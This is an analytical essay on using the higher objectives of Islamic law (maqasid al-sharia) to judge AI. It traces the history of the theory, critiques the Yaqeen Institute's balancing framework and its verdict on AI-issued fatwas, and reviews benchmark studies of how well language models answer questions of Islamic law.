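# Judging the risks of AI by the higher objectives of Islamic law (maqasid al-sharia)

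## The five objectives of Islamic law

The higher objectives of Islamic law (*maqasid al-sharia*) are the purposes that most Muslim jurists believe the law as a whole serves. The five on the standard list are the protection of religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. Jurists worked out the theory between the eleventh and fourteenth centuries, at first to help them decide which rulings they could extend to new cases. Scholars revived it in the late twentieth century, and since about 2020 academics, research centers and official religious bodies have proposed using it to judge artificial intelligence.

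Most of those proposals deal with present harms, such as biased decisions and lost privacy. But the objectives of protecting life and intellect also seem to bear on two larger dangers. The first is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A disease that killed everyone or a tyranny that no later generation could escape would qualify, but a war that killed millions and left the survivors able to rebuild would not. The second is epistemic harm, which is damage to people's ability to know, to reason, or to tell true from false. It ranges from one person believing a forged recording to a whole public being unable to tell which recordings are genuine.

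### Revealed law and human reasoning about it

Sharia in the strict sense is the guidance that Muslims believe God revealed in the Qur'an and in the Sunna, the example of the Prophet Muhammad. Fiqh is human reasoning about what that guidance requires. Hashem (2023), in *Maqāṣid al-Sharīʿah*, warns against treating fiqh as "law" in the modern sense. A state has one law, but fiqh has several schools, and people who follow different ones may belong to the same country or even the same family. Fiqh also covers matters that no state could police. It grades acts, including prayer and personal hygiene, as required, recommended, permissible, discouraged or forbidden.

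When the texts do not settle a question, a qualified jurist works out an answer by his own reasoning, called ijtihad. A fatwa is a qualified scholar's answer to a legal question. Among Sunnis, Hashem explains, it binds nobody and other scholars may dispute it; a Shia Muslim can choose a different jurist. A judge's decision is binding because a political authority appointed the judge, but only within that authority's borders. So no scholar, council or court can issue a ruling that binds all Muslims, and the weight of a fatwa on AI from Doha or Cairo depends on its arguments and its author's reputation.

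Maslaha is a benefit or public interest that the law recognizes, and its opposite, mafsada, is a harm. Hashem gives the usual division of benefits into three kinds. The texts endorse some, such as those of working hard to support a family, and rule out others, such as the gains from usury. They do not address countless others, such as those of opening a new road in a town. For this third kind, a jurist needs a general idea of what the law is for, and the theory of the objectives is the main attempt to provide one.

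### From al-Juwayni to al-Shatibi

Scattered references to the law's purposes go back at least to the tenth century, but the classification starts with al-Juwayni (d. 1085). A jurist can extend a ruling to a new case by analogy only if he can tell what the ruling is for, so al-Juwayni sorted rulings by purpose. The Moroccan jurist Ahmad al-Raysuni reconstructs the scheme in *Imam Al-Shatibi's Theory of the Higher Objectives and Intents of Islamic Law*, published by the Virginia-based International Institute of Islamic Thought (IIIT). Some rulings serve necessities, as retaliation for murder does, and some serve general needs. Others cultivate good character, either by command or by recommendation. Al-Juwayni allowed for a last class with no discernible purpose, but thought it very hard to imagine any examples. Leaving out that class and combining the two kinds of character-building gives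 the three ranks that every later writer uses.

Al-Juwayni's pupil al-Ghazali (d. 1111) supplied the list. In an early book he named life, intellect, chastity and property, and treated the interests of religion separately. In *al-Mustasfa*, his mature work on legal theory, he put religion first and replaced chastity with progeny, which many later jurists called "lineage". He also used the list to define maslaha (benefit). In the passage reproduced in Islam101's *Al-Ghazali on Sharia*, whatever advances the protection of the five counts as a benefit and whatever fails to protect them counts as a harm. He said he did not mean benefit in the ordinary sense of what people find useful. A profitable business that ruins its customers' minds is therefore not a maslaha, even if many people want it.

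Al-Ghazali thought the list was obvious. He argued that no religion, and no law meant to reform humanity, could leave the five unprotected, and that all laws forbade unbelief, murder, illicit sex, theft and intoxicants. That is not true of legal systems today, since many states punish neither unbelief nor drinking, but the claim holds up much better for life and property. According to *History and Jurisprudence of the Maqāṣid* (Kamali, 2021), al-Ghazali actually derived the list from the punishments that the Qur'an and Sunna prescribe. Each punishment upholds some value, and he took those values to be the essential ones. This derivation causes trouble when jurists ask whether there might be a sixth objective.

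Al-Amidi (d. 1233) used the objectives to choose between conflicting analogies and declared the list complete. According to the IIIT study, legal theory after him declined into abridgments, commentaries on the abridgments and summaries of the commentaries.

The exception was al-Shatibi (d. 1388), a jurist of Granada, who devoted a whole part of his *al-Muwafaqat* to the objectives. He took the three ranks and the five goods from his predecessors almost unchanged, but added a proof and a systematic theory, which he extended to all areas of the law. Oxford Islamic Studies Online's *Shāṭibī, Abū Isḥāq* (2020) finds little mention of him in the centuries after his death, and suggests that his sprawling style and controversial reputation may be the reason. Kamali relates that as late as the 1960s, a doctoral candidate at al-Azhar, the seminary and university in Cairo, had to remove the word *maqasid*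 from a dissertation title because some examiners were suspicious of it.

Since the 1980s the theory has spread through law faculties and into banking and bioethics, and al-Shatibi's name has become synonymous with it. Everyday legal practice has changed less. Al-Raysuni (2026), in *Islamic Legislation*, complains that jurists still collect every particular text that might touch a question and use the universal principles, if at all, as a literary preface. Al-Raysuni's example is a jurist on a television program about road deaths who struggled to connect scattered texts with modern traffic, although general principles protecting life, health and wealth were available.

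### How al-Shatibi argued for the objectives

The Qur'an gives reasons for some rules. Washing before prayer is for purity (5:6), prayer restrains people from shameful deeds (29:45), and there is life in *qisas*, or retaliation for murder or injury (2:179). But al-Shatibi admitted that no verse states that the law as a whole exists for people's benefit. The Zahiris, a literalist school, accepted only purposes identified in a clear text.

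Al-Shatibi addressed this through induction (*istiqra*). He began with texts and rulings from every area of the law, including worship, trade, family life and punishment. Each is weak evidence of a general purpose on its own, because the report may be unreliable, the wording may have another meaning, or another text may conflict with it. But he found that, taken together, they consistently supported the protection of the same basic interests. He argued that their agreement provides a certainty that none of them provides alone. He compared this to how everybody knows that Hatim, a proverbial figure of Arab tradition, was generous, or that Ali, the Prophet's cousin, was brave. Any one of the stories about them could be false, but no one who has heard them all doubts the conclusion. A few rulings that don't fit do not refute the general purpose, since in legal matters al-Shatibi counted a principle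 as universal if it held for the great majority of cases.

Simple arithmetic shows the argument's appeal. If each of ten texts has an independent 30 percent chance of misleading its reader, the chance that all ten mislead is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million. But a critic should question whether the texts are independent. A reader already convinced that God legislates for human benefit may find benefit in every text for that reason, and then the tenth text adds little to the first. The IIIT study more or less treats this conviction as a starting point, since it bases the theory partly on the belief that God's law can only be wise and merciful, and partly on induction. This is not a problem for a believer, but it means that the theory does not rest on induction alone.

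Other jurists and logicians objected to the word "certainty". On the usual view, which owes something to Aristotle, a survey of most cases gives a well-founded opinion, and only a survey of every case gives knowledge. The Tunisian jurist Tahir Ibn Ashur (d. 1973) did more than almost anyone to revive the subject, but he rejected al-Shatibi's claim that the universal principles of jurisprudence are all conclusive and called the argument for it fruitless (Masud 2022, *La teoria de al Shatibi sobre los objetivos de la shari‘a*). Kamali's middle position seems about right. He holds that the five objectives are certain in principle, but that hardly anyone can claim certainty about all the details that fall under them.

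### Three ranks, and two sides of protection

Necessities (*daruriyyat*) are what life cannot do without. Al-Shatibi identifies them by the results of losing them, which are disorder and loss of life in this world and ruin in the next. The five goods are necessities, and retaliation for murder is the standard example of a rule that serves one of them. Needs (*hajiyyat*) are interests that ease hardship when met, though people could get by without them. Allowing travelers to break the Ramadan fast serves a need. Refinements (*tahsiniyyat*) improve life and manners, as when worshippers put on perfume for the Friday prayer.

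When interests of different rank conflict, the higher one takes priority. Prayer, for example, has conditions such as ritual purity and facing Mecca. Someone who cannot meet one of them should pray anyway, because insisting on the condition would mean losing the prayer itself. Al-Shatibi still considered the lower ranks indispensable, because a society that abandoned all its needs and refinements would eventually damage its necessities too. He compared the lower ranks to the ground around a sanctuary, where anyone who grazes a flock is liable to stray inside.

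The rank of an interest also depends on how many people it concerns. Al-Juwayni saw trade as a need for the individual and a necessity for the community, because one person can forgo a sale, but a community in which nobody could exchange anything would soon be in serious trouble. Kamali treats leasing the same way, and grants that ranking interests always involves some value judgment.

At every rank, the law protects a good in two ways. Rules on the side of existence bring the good into being and sustain it. Rules on the side of non-existence guard against its loss, which for al-Shatibi included anticipated losses as well as those already under way. The IIIT study and Kamali give examples of both, and *The Science of Shariah Objectives* (2001), a textbook published by Obeikan, adds some for the protection of life.

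| Objective | A rule that establishes the good | A classical rule that wards off its loss |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | The duties of prayer and almsgiving | The death penalty for apostasy |
| Life | The duty to take food, drink and medical treatment | Retaliation for murder |
| Intellect | The encouragement of learning | The ban on intoxicants |
| Lineage | The sanctioning of marriage | The penalties for adultery |
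| Property | The validity of trade | The punishment of theft |

Al-Ghazali's evidence for the list comes mostly from the right-hand column, which is much harsher than the left. The left-hand column leaves more room for new applications because there are many more ways to sustain a good than to punish an attack on it.

### Whether the list is closed

Al-Ghazali named five objectives without saying that there could be no others. Al-Amidi did say so, arguing that anyone who observes the world will find no essential aim beyond them, though he qualified this with "for the most part". A later jurist, Ibn Amir al-Hajj, claimed that induction also supports the limit. A survey of rulings can show that the law protects five goods, but showing that it protects no sixth of equal importance would require examining every ruling and having a reliable way to tell necessities from slightly less urgent goods.

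The first serious candidate for a sixth objective was honor. Kamali credits al-Qarafi (d. 1285) with adding it. But al-Qarafi's sentence, as quoted in IslamOnline's *إشكالات في ترتيب المقاصد الكلية*, lists the usual five and then adds "and, it is said, honor", which reads more like a report of someone else's opinion. Yusuf (2016) reads it the same way in *On the Limitation and Openendedness of the Shari‘ah’s Necessary Universals*, the fullest recent defense of the closed list. Ibn al-Subki (d. 1370) did include honor outright, and al-Shawkani (d. 1834) defended its inclusion on the grounds that sensible people will sacrifice their lives and money before their honor, and that slander carries a prescribed penalty, as offenses against the other five goods do.

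Ibn Ashur answered that a prescribed penalty does not show that what it protects is a necessity, and he placed honor among the needs. Al-Raysuni thinks protecting honor is a complement to protecting lineage. He argues that if honor counts as a necessity, then faith, worship, work and even eating have an equal claim.

If Ibn Ashur is right that penalties do not mark out necessities, then al-Ghazali's method of deriving the original five, as Kamali describes it, fails too, and the list has to rest on induction or on the plain importance of the goods themselves. Kamali tries distinguishing the penalties by severity. Slander and wine-drinking carry lighter punishments than the other offenses in the group, which suggests to him that the values behind them belong to the second rank. But the rule on wine is the classical evidence for protecting the intellect, so by that test intellect would drop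 out of the necessities along with honor, though Kamali still counts it among them. It seems better to reject the test and keep intellect on the list.

Other writers have abandoned the fixed number. Ibn Taymiyya (d. 1328) added the keeping of contracts, the rights of neighbors, trustworthiness and several more. Among modern scholars, Yusuf al-Qaradawi proposed freedom, human dignity and fraternity, arguing that the Qur'an and Sunna support them both in detail and in their overall weight, the same kind of argument al-Shatibi used. Kamali would add economic development and scientific research. Gamal Eldin Attia thought the classical list too concerned with individuals and drew up twenty-four objectives for the individual, the family, the Muslim community and humanity. Abd al-Majid al-Najjar thought five too few for modern conditions and added the natural human constitution, the social fabric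 and the environment. In IslamOnline's *طبيعة المقاصد الشرعية في ضوء ثنائية الدين والإنسان* (2026), Muhammad Abd al-Fattah Ammar compared religion and the human being to principles that stand above a constitution. In his view, the objectives beneath those two cannot be a closed set because human life keeps changing.

Yusuf replies that nearly all the proposed additions are parts of the original five objectives or means to them. Yusuf places international protection of human rights under life, for instance, and the environment under property. Some of these placements are forced, since a poisoned river threatens lives before it threatens anyone's wealth. Yusuf is more persuasive on the charge of individualism, because al-Shatibi had already divided the necessities into those each person is responsible for and those the community must secure together.

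Yusuf's weakest argument is about the strength of the Muslim community as a whole, which is on Attia's list. Yusuf argues that this strength cannot be a necessity because Muslims have long lived under foreign powers and have not died out. But Muslims have also survived religious persecution and plunder, and nobody takes religion or property off the list for that reason.

The dispute mostly affects the rank of goods such as freedom. A jurist who counts freedom as a necessity can weigh it directly against other necessities, while one who sees it as a means to protecting life or intellect gives it weight only as far as it contributes to them. In practice the two camps are closer than they sound, because Yusuf is willing to restate the old goods in modern terms, so that protecting the intellect includes spreading scientific thinking and resisting the herd mentality. Life appears on all of these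 lists and intellect on nearly all. The philosopher Taha Abderrahmane, however, whose scheme puts moral and spiritual values first and bodily ones last, does not give intellect a place of its own.

Kamali wants the list to stay open but is also the most worried about abuse. Some people now use the word maqāṣid without much understanding, so that "anyone who likes an idea then claims it to be one of the maqāṣid!" Ibn Ashur had set conditions to prevent this. A genuine objective must rest on strong evidence, be open to inspection, apply generally rather than to some faction, and have clear boundaries. Kamali applies these conditions to good government and finds that it meets them in principle, though its details remain open to dispute. He would therefore like a learned council to approve a proposed objective before lawmakers rely on it. Such a council could restrain the legislature that consulted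 it, but Muslims elsewhere would be free to keep a different list.

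## How a jurist gets from the objectives to a verdict on an AI system

To decide whether a particular chatbot or camera network should be used, a jurist has to work out which of the five goods it affects, and which should give way when they conflict. *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of how to do this. It was written for the Yaqeen Institute, a Muslim research organization in the United States, and its five authors include trained Islamic scholars and computer scientists. They call the method the jurisprudence of balancing, where balancing (*muwazana*) means weighing benefits and harms against each other.

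The framework limits how jurists can weigh benefits against harms, and who can do so. Balancing does not apply to an act that Islamic law clearly forbids, so a lender could not justify an AI system that sells usurious loans by showing that many borrowers like it. Non-specialists should not draw conclusions from the framework on their own. The first limit can be hard to apply, because a jurist must decide whether an old prohibition covers a new system before weighing anything. For example, if a company offers a chatbot that speaks in a dead parent's voice, a jurist can consider the comfort it brings only after deciding that it does not count as deception, which Islamic law forbids.

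### From an objective to a design rule

AbuTaleb and colleagues start with the general objectives but consider them too broad to regulate an algorithm directly. They therefore argue that scholars and technologists should agree on narrower objectives for the digital domain, and they trace the idea of objectives for a single field to Ibn Ashur. Each narrower objective explains the purpose of particular design rules.

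In one example, the general objective is to protect the intellect. The digital objective is for AI systems to openly support people's moral reasoning instead of deceptively replacing it. Two design rules serve that purpose. A system must disclose its limitations, and it must refer personal religious questions to a qualified scholar. If the rules work, people gain an actual benefit (maslaha).

None of the steps from the general objective to the particular verdict is a deduction. Another jurist could start from the same objective and conclude that AI systems should refuse moral questions, or that they should answer them as accurately as possible, since true beliefs are good for the mind too. To conclude that AI should support people's reasoning rather than replace it, a jurist has to believe that people reason worse when a machine does it for them. That is probably right, but it is a psychological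 claim that needs evidence from studies of people.

### Three kinds of balancing

A Muslim school may be able to afford AI tutoring or software that helps preserve Arabic, but not both. AbuTaleb and colleagues give several rules for choosing between benefits in such cases. What is obligatory comes before what is recommended, and a benefit to many comes before a benefit to few. When resources are short, a communal duty (*fard kifaya*), which lapses for everyone else once enough people fulfil it, generally comes before an individual one. These rules do not settle the school's choice, since its governors could plausibly call either purchase a communal duty.

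In other cases every option does harm, and the jurist looks for the least harmful one. The precedent is the Prophet's advice against rebuilding the Kaaba, the shrine at Mecca, on its original foundations. Rebuilding would have been religiously better but might have shaken the faith of new converts. A modern case is facial recognition, which can help police find missing children but can also help a state persecute a minority, as China has done with the Uyghurs. A country that had to choose between a total ban and a risk of abuse would need to estimate which would do less harm.

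They think most AI systems produce inseparable benefits and harms. Social media algorithms, for example, connect Muslims with distant scholars but also spread falsehoods about Islam. The model for such cases is a verse of the Qur'an about wine and gambling (2:219), which says that both bring people some benefit but that "their sin is greater than their benefit". The verse shows that one can compare benefits and harms of different kinds. It is less helpful on how to compare them, because God has already judged which is greater for wine, while a jurist assessing a recommendation algorithm has to work that out. On the traditional account, some Muslims kept drinking after this verse and stopped only when a later one (5:90) told them to, so a finding of greater harm did not yet amount to a ban.

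### Preventing harm before securing benefit

The examples do not fit their labels very well. The Prophet gave up a benefit at the Kaaba to avoid a harm, rather than choosing between two harms. Facial recognition poses a choice between harms only if failing to find a missing child counts as a harm rather than a lost benefit. The label matters because a classical maxim puts preventing harm ahead of securing benefits. The maxim favors restriction whenever a harm is weighed against a benefit, but it doesn't help when there are harms on both sides.

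AbuTaleb and colleagues illustrate the maxim with an AI system that would improve children's education but might expose some of them to harmful content. They say preventing the exposure comes first, even if that means losing the improvement. They do not specify how likely the exposure is, how bad the content is, or how much the children would learn. Taken literally, the maxim makes these details irrelevant. It would also forbid surgery, which kills some patients, and cars, which kill some pedestrians. It would rule out the legal research tools that AbuTaleb and colleagues permit in the same paper, since a search engine can mislead the scholar who uses it. And it would rule out the Yaqeen Institute's own use of AI, which AbuTaleb, Aboussad and Alkiek (2025) describe, along with its safeguards, in *How Yaqeen Institute Approaches AI*.

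A more moderate classical reading comes from Izz al-Din Ibn Abd al-Salam (d. 1262), whose treatise on benefits and harms AbuTaleb and colleagues cite. He held that when a benefit and a harm are inseparable, the larger one determines the ruling, so people should accept the harm if the benefit is greater. This reading also makes better sense of the wine verse, because there would be no reason to compare the sizes of harm and benefit if any harm outranked any benefit. The maxim therefore works best as a presumption for close cases. AbuTaleb and colleagues seem to use it this way, since they conclude that the harms of AI fatwas "decisively outweigh" the benefits, a comparison that would be unnecessary if harms always took priority.

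### The five conditions

AbuTaleb and colleagues list five conditions for doing the weighing properly. Each condition has classical roots, but they acknowledge that the list itself is "a contemporary systematization". Suleiman Hani, one of the coauthors, had presented a paper on it at a 2025 conference of the Assembly of Muslim Jurists of America.

The jurist must know the objectives and the legal maxims to tell which goods are at stake and what rank each holds. A system that diagnoses disease, for example, serves the protection of life.

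The jurist next verifies that a legal category applies to the case (*tahqiq al-manat*), a step Ibn Taymiyya called the essence of ijtihad. For AI, the jurist asks whether a system is merely a tool or needs new treatment. The answer depends on how autonomous and predictable the system is, and on whether it can produce things its programmers could not foresee. AbuTaleb and colleagues treat AI as a tool when they discuss liability. They reject comparisons with a child or a trained dog because developers can constrain an AI system by design, so they place the blame for any damage on whoever built, deployed or used it. How far developers can constrain a system is an engineering question, and elsewhere in the paper AbuTaleb and colleagues say that even the makers of language models cannot fully explain the models' answers.

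The third condition is knowledge of the actual circumstances (*fiqh al-waqi'*). A jurist has to learn how language models work, what biases researchers have found in them, and how they affect jobs and friendships. Any verdict is provisional because facts about AI go out of date within months.

Fourth, the jurist considers consequences. Al-Shatibi made it a principle that whether an act is permissible depends partly on what it leads to. An AI tutor, for example, may help a pupil now but weaken the pupil's independent thinking later. This step includes blocking the means (*sadd al-dhara'i*), which is forbidding something otherwise allowed because it leads to harm. AbuTaleb and colleagues would extend this to harms that are neither immediate nor certain.

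Finally, the jurist sets priorities. Issues that affect whole communities come before those that affect individuals, and threats to life come before matters of convenience. Definite harms count for more than speculative benefits, and a new technology is less urgent if there is another way to do the job. The paper suggests that seminaries keep a list of AI questions in order of priority and update the public on it. It does not explain what to do when these factors conflict, as when a grave harm threatens a few people and a slight one threatens millions. It also gives no rule for weighing a definite benefit against a speculative harm, though its own test case partly involves that comparison.

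### The case of AI-issued fatwas

AbuTaleb and colleagues work through only one case in full, that of whether AI systems may issue fatwas. They begin with the benefits. The world's Muslims, who number about 1.9 billion, have too few qualified scholars, especially where Muslims are a minority. A chatbot can adapt its answer to the questioner's school of law, country and level of knowledge, search the legal literature quickly, and answer consistently on points that scholars have already settled.

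They weigh this against four harms. Language models may misjudge the context of a question. A mufti, a scholar who gives fatwas, should perceive what the questioner needs and whether strictness or leniency would do more good, which they think no current AI system can do. Models trained mostly on English and Western material may gradually shift Islamic law toward secular assumptions. Answers that only look authoritative would bypass the long training and licensing that qualify a scholar.

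Then they apply the conditions. They treat the protection of religion as the paramount objective, which accurate guidance serves and false guidance threatens. They class wider access to guidance as a refinement, the lowest of the three ranks, because a delayed fatwa is usually only an inconvenience. This ranking almost settles the case, since a refinement cannot outweigh a necessity such as the protection of religion.

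The paper recognizes only two legal categories, issuing a new ruling and transmitting an established one. Issuing a ruling takes ijtihad, whereas even a child can transmit one by reading from a book. The paper argues that AI systems can at best transmit, because they lack comprehension and consciousness. But it also reports that models solve Olympiad-level problems and pass bar exams, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they only recite.

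The division also leaves out much of what muftis do. Omran, Hassan and Hassan (2026), in *Artificial Reasoning and Islamic Law*, describe the six ranks into which the Syrian scholar Wahba al-Zuhayli (d. 2015) divided jurists, from the founder of a school's method down to the mere follower. Just above the follower is the "jurist of fatwa", who applies the school's existing rulings without fully mastering its reasoning or devising new analogies. Some classical writers even allowed for muftis competent in only one field. An AI system could conceivably fill such a modest role, but Omran and colleagues think it would fail because a mufti has to know the questioner's intention, the local customs and the likely effects of a ruling, which a model cannot reliably infer. They cite al-Juwayni's view that even an expert in legal theory cannot issue fatwas without practical experience. This argument is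 better than the one from consciousness, but a chatbot can ask about some of these things, and a mufti who answers letters from strangers does not know much more.

AbuTaleb and colleagues grant that recent models are accurate, but object that companies can change them overnight without users noticing and that nobody can trace how the models reach an answer. They predict, among other consequences, that people will gradually stop consulting living scholars, that doctrine will follow online opinion, and that rulings will become rigid. They would restrict AI guidance to block these outcomes, even if engineers could prevent every major error. They note that printing and the internet also disrupted religious authority, and that some scholars in Arabia opposed the radio as sorcery until King Abdulaziz ibn Saud had them listen in Riyadh to men reciting the Qur'an in Mecca. If those scholars had succeeded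 in blocking the means to the harm they feared, they would also have prevented broadcasts of the Qur'an.

Setting priorities adds little, because this step weighs harm to religion against "convenience benefits", a phrase that already assumes the earlier ranking. It does offer an alternative, which is to have AI assist human scholars.

They conclude that an AI system may retrieve and pass on settled rulings. It may not issue fatwas on its own, derive new rulings, or apply general rules to someone's personal circumstances. Scholars may use it for research as long as the analysis and conclusions are their own. It may help with teaching if it carries clear disclaimers and directs personal questions to a scholar. Muslim organizations that use AI tools should have committees of scholars and engineers vet the tools and approve any updates.

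### Whether access to guidance is only a refinement

The ranking of access is the weakest step in the argument. AbuTaleb and colleagues remark earlier that for many Muslims in places without scholars, the practical alternative to AI guidance is "a complete absence of guidance", but when they rank access, they consider only a delay. They also contrast refinements with necessities and skip needs, the rank in between, which covers the traveler who may break the Ramadan fast. A convert who does not know whether her prayers are valid, and has nobody to ask, is surely closer to that traveler than to a worshipper who lacks a refinement such as perfume. If she cannot find out how to pray at all, a necessity is at stake, since prayer is one of the duties that sustain religion.

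They also judge lost access and wrong answers by different standards. They give lost access little weight because it rarely threatens a whole community's faith, but neither does a wrong answer about ablutions. If many small errors can add up to a danger to religion, so can many unanswered questions. Al-Juwayni reasoned this way when he ranked trade higher for the community than for the individual.

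Al-Shatibi's view that someone who cannot face Mecca should pray anyway supports the same conclusion. By analogy, someone who cannot reach a qualified scholar should perhaps take the best guidance available. The analogy is not exact, because a prayer in the wrong direction is still a prayer, but wrong guidance can lead people into sins they would otherwise have avoided.

The paper's ranking of AI as a "refinement" has a better defense than the one the paper gives. Anyone who can open a chatbot can usually also search a fatwa website or write to a scholar abroad. For them, AI adds speed and a more personal answer, so "refinement" may be roughly right. But AI is a need for people whose language or situation the websites do not cover, so a single rank cannot be right for all 1.9 billion Muslims.

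Calling access a need would not refute the verdict, because a necessity takes priority over a need. But the jurist would have to compare AI with what people do without it. Suppose a hundred people with no scholar to ask must decide whether they have to make up a missed fast. If sixty would guess correctly and eighty-five would get the correct answer from a model, the model cuts mistakes from forty to fifteen. A jurist who counts only the fifteen will forbid something that leaves religion better protected. If only fifty would get the correct answer from the model, the ban would make sense.

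### How well models answer questions of Islamic law

Some of the evidence that AbuTaleb and colleagues cite is old. The error rates of 17 to 34 percent are for commercial legal research tools in early 2024, and their main evidence of prejudice against Muslims is a 2021 study of GPT-3. They acknowledge that newer models are much better, and claim that these models rarely fabricate citations but still misread context.

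*IslamicTurathBench* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favorable results for the models. The researchers, most of whom work at Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Doha, compiled 3,465 questions on 35 works of Islamic scholarship, including law, theology and the study of hadith (reports about the Prophet). They tested ten systems between December 2025 and March 2026. Three professors of Islamic studies answered 148 of the questions without looking anything up. Fanar-Sadiq and Islamic-RAG are systems built for Islamic questions. A perfect score is 1.

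| Respondent | Multiple choice | Questions on a supplied passage | Open questions, no passage | All 148 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three professors | 0.884 | 0.632 | 0.748 | 0.754 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.771 | 0.900 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.870 | 0.917 | 0.667 | 0.818 |
| Fanar-Sadiq | 0.891 | 0.747 | 0.666 | 0.768 |
| Islamic-RAG | 0.891 | 0.762 | 0.664 | 0.772 |

Google's Gemini-3-Pro beat the professors on every type of question, though only narrowly on the open ones. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the professors had to answer outside their specialties and a working mufti would look things up. Gaben and colleagues also used an earlier Gemini model to draft questions, and language models graded the open answers. The professors scored low even on passages they had in front of them, which suggests that the grading may have rewarded thoroughness as well as understanding.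 Still, it is no longer safe to assume that a chatbot will be less accurate than a scholar about what is in the books. Its confidence may be a poorer guide to whether it is right. On open questions across the full set, GPT-5.1's average stated confidence exceeded its average score by 0.247.

In *IslamicLegalBench*, Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, most of them released in 2025, on answering from memory and got much worse results. The 718 questions cover seven schools of law, and the best model, GPT-5, answered 67.65 percent correctly. Its reported "hallucination" rate is 21.25 percent, but the paper counts every incorrect answer as a hallucination, so the figure does not show how often the model invented something. More than a third of the questions are only about whether a named book deals with a named concept, which few people would ask a mufti.

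When Elmahjub and colleagues broke the results down by task, the best score was 56 percent for listing the exact conditions of a contract or ruling and 83 percent for explaining the rationale behind a ruling. These scores fit poorly with the Yaqeen verdict, which lets AI transmit settled rulings but forbids it to reason, because models without access to the texts did worse at the permitted task. The real gap may be smaller, since they suspect that fluent general explanations hide ignorance of the texts.

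They also asked 51 questions that contained a false assumption. One asked for the eight conditions that Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, set for a sale with payment in advance. He set six, but Meta's Llama 4 Maverick listed eight. Six of the nine models accepted the false assumption more than 40 percent of the time, and the worst did so 86 percent of the time. This is probably the most worrying of these results for fatwas, because people who ask for one often have the law or the facts slightly wrong, and a good mufti corrects them.

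Many legal questions have no single right answer. In *IslamicMMLU*, Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models 10,013 multiple-choice questions, and average accuracy ranged from 39.8 to 93.8 percent. They separately scored 800 of the questions, in which every option was correct according to one of the four main Sunni schools. The answers showed which school each model favors when the user does not name one, and the models' preferences varied. Shafi'i jurists, for example, regard congregational prayer as a communal duty, Hanbalis as an individual duty, and Malikis as only recommended. A Maliki who unknowingly receives a Hanbali answer may adopt a rule that his own school does not endorse, and this would not lower the model's accuracy score.

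In *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research*, Akbar, Hussain and colleagues (2026) support the Yaqeen paper on fabricated citations. They collected answers from six AI systems to ordinary questions, such as what to do if one cannot wake up for the dawn prayer. The systems were most reliable on the Qur'an and ethics, and noticeably weaker on law and on topics where the schools differ. Outright fabrications were occasional, but incomplete references and missing attributions recurred. The study is small, since its conclusions are based on only half of its fifty questions.

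AbuTaleb and colleagues also expect fewer fabricated references when a system searches a trusted collection before it answers, a method called retrieval. The evidence on how much retrieval improves answers is mixed. In a three-question trial published by ZMO, a research center in Berlin, a specialist retrieval system did better than three general chatbots. But on the full set of questions from Gaben and colleagues, the retrieval systems Fanar-Sadiq and Islamic-RAG scored about 0.75, while Gemini-3-Pro scored 0.89. Fanar-Sadiq outscored a general-purpose Fanar model, which scored 0.63. Retrieval may therefore improve a weaker model without making it as good as a strong one.

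Apart from some of Akbar's questions, none of this tests what the verdict forbids, which is applying rules to a person's own situation. *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning* comes closer by comparing ChatGPT's answers with fourteen human fatwas on yoga, but it used GPT-4o and limits its conclusions to that model. Companies have since replaced most of the models in these benchmarks with stronger ones. The studies don't show whether a current model would give the right answer to eighty-five or fifty of the hundred people with a missed fast.

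### Who answers for a ruling

Higher scores alone would not overturn the verdict. AbuTaleb and colleagues make their best argument outside the worked case, and it is about responsibility. A scholar forms an intention, can explain how he reached a ruling, and is liable for it before God and the community. Nobody is responsible for a model's answer in that way. Progress in AI does not affect this argument, because the argument doesn't depend on what machines can understand. But it doesn't support the full ban, because a scholar who checks an AI system's draft and signs it takes responsibility for it, even if the draft applies a rule to somebody's personal circumstances.

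Ab Razak et al. (2026), who also start from the protection of religion, propose a similar arrangement in which a system would search a vetted collection of fatwas, label the authority behind its answers, and refer some questions to accredited muftis. Saudi Arabia's Fatwa Robot, as Elmahjub and colleagues describe it, already draws only on approved fatwas and connects the user to a live scholar when a question goes beyond them. Such a system has to identify questions it can't answer reliably, which is a different ability from answering correctly. Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025) found in *Sacred or Synthetic?* that GPT-4o gave the most accurate rulings of the models they tested, but that Gemini and Fanar were better at declining to answer.

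Referral also requires enough scholars, and the shortage of them was the main reason for considering AI. But if AI drafted the routine answers, the same number of scholars could handle many more questions, including some from people who now have nobody to ask.

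## Academic frameworks built on the objectives, and whether they decide cases

AbuTaleb and colleagues judged one case and reached a verdict. Most other academics who apply the objectives to AI propose a standard and leave others to apply it. Some consider the character of the people who build and use AI, some consider the benefit it brings, and many check each of the five goods in turn. If these differences matter, the frameworks should give different answers about the same system.

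### Joining the objectives to virtue

Amana Raquib, who had already written a book on the Islamic ethics of technology, published the most ambitious of these frameworks in 2022 with her colleagues Channa, Zubair and Qadir. In *Between Code and Creed*, Wong-A-Foe (2025) calls it a prescriptive framework grounded in the objectives and in virtue ethics, which centers on good character. Raquib and her colleagues complain that people who discuss AI ask how to use a system but rarely ask why anyone should want it.

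Some scholars who combine the objectives with virtue ethics reject consequentialism, which judges acts only by their results, as a sufficient test for AI. Philosophers still disagree about what utility is, and whoever calculates it brings biases to the task. Nobody can foresee all the effects of a technology that changes people's values as it spreads. In these scholars' scheme, the objectives supply shared values, and virtues enable designers, officials and users to act on them.

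Self-driving cars show what the appeal to virtue adds. Raquib and her colleagues doubt that anyone knows whether such cars will reduce accidents. But even if the cars do, they argue, driving teaches people responsibility and empathy, and a person who never learns these may kill someone in a rage away from the road. This is not very convincing, because they offer no evidence that driving improves anyone's character, and the behaviour of many motorists suggests the opposite. The objectives also seem to count against the argument, because life is a necessity and learning such virtues by driving is at best a need.

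Their treatment of medical diagnosis is better. Saving a patient's life serves a necessity, but they class saving it more efficiently as a refinement. A hospital should therefore not adopt a diagnostic system for efficiency alone if it endangers patients more than a human doctor would. A hospital can apply this test by counting the mistakes that doctors and the system make on the same patients. Classing speed as a refinement is less convincing, since a stroke patient may die if the diagnosis comes an hour late.

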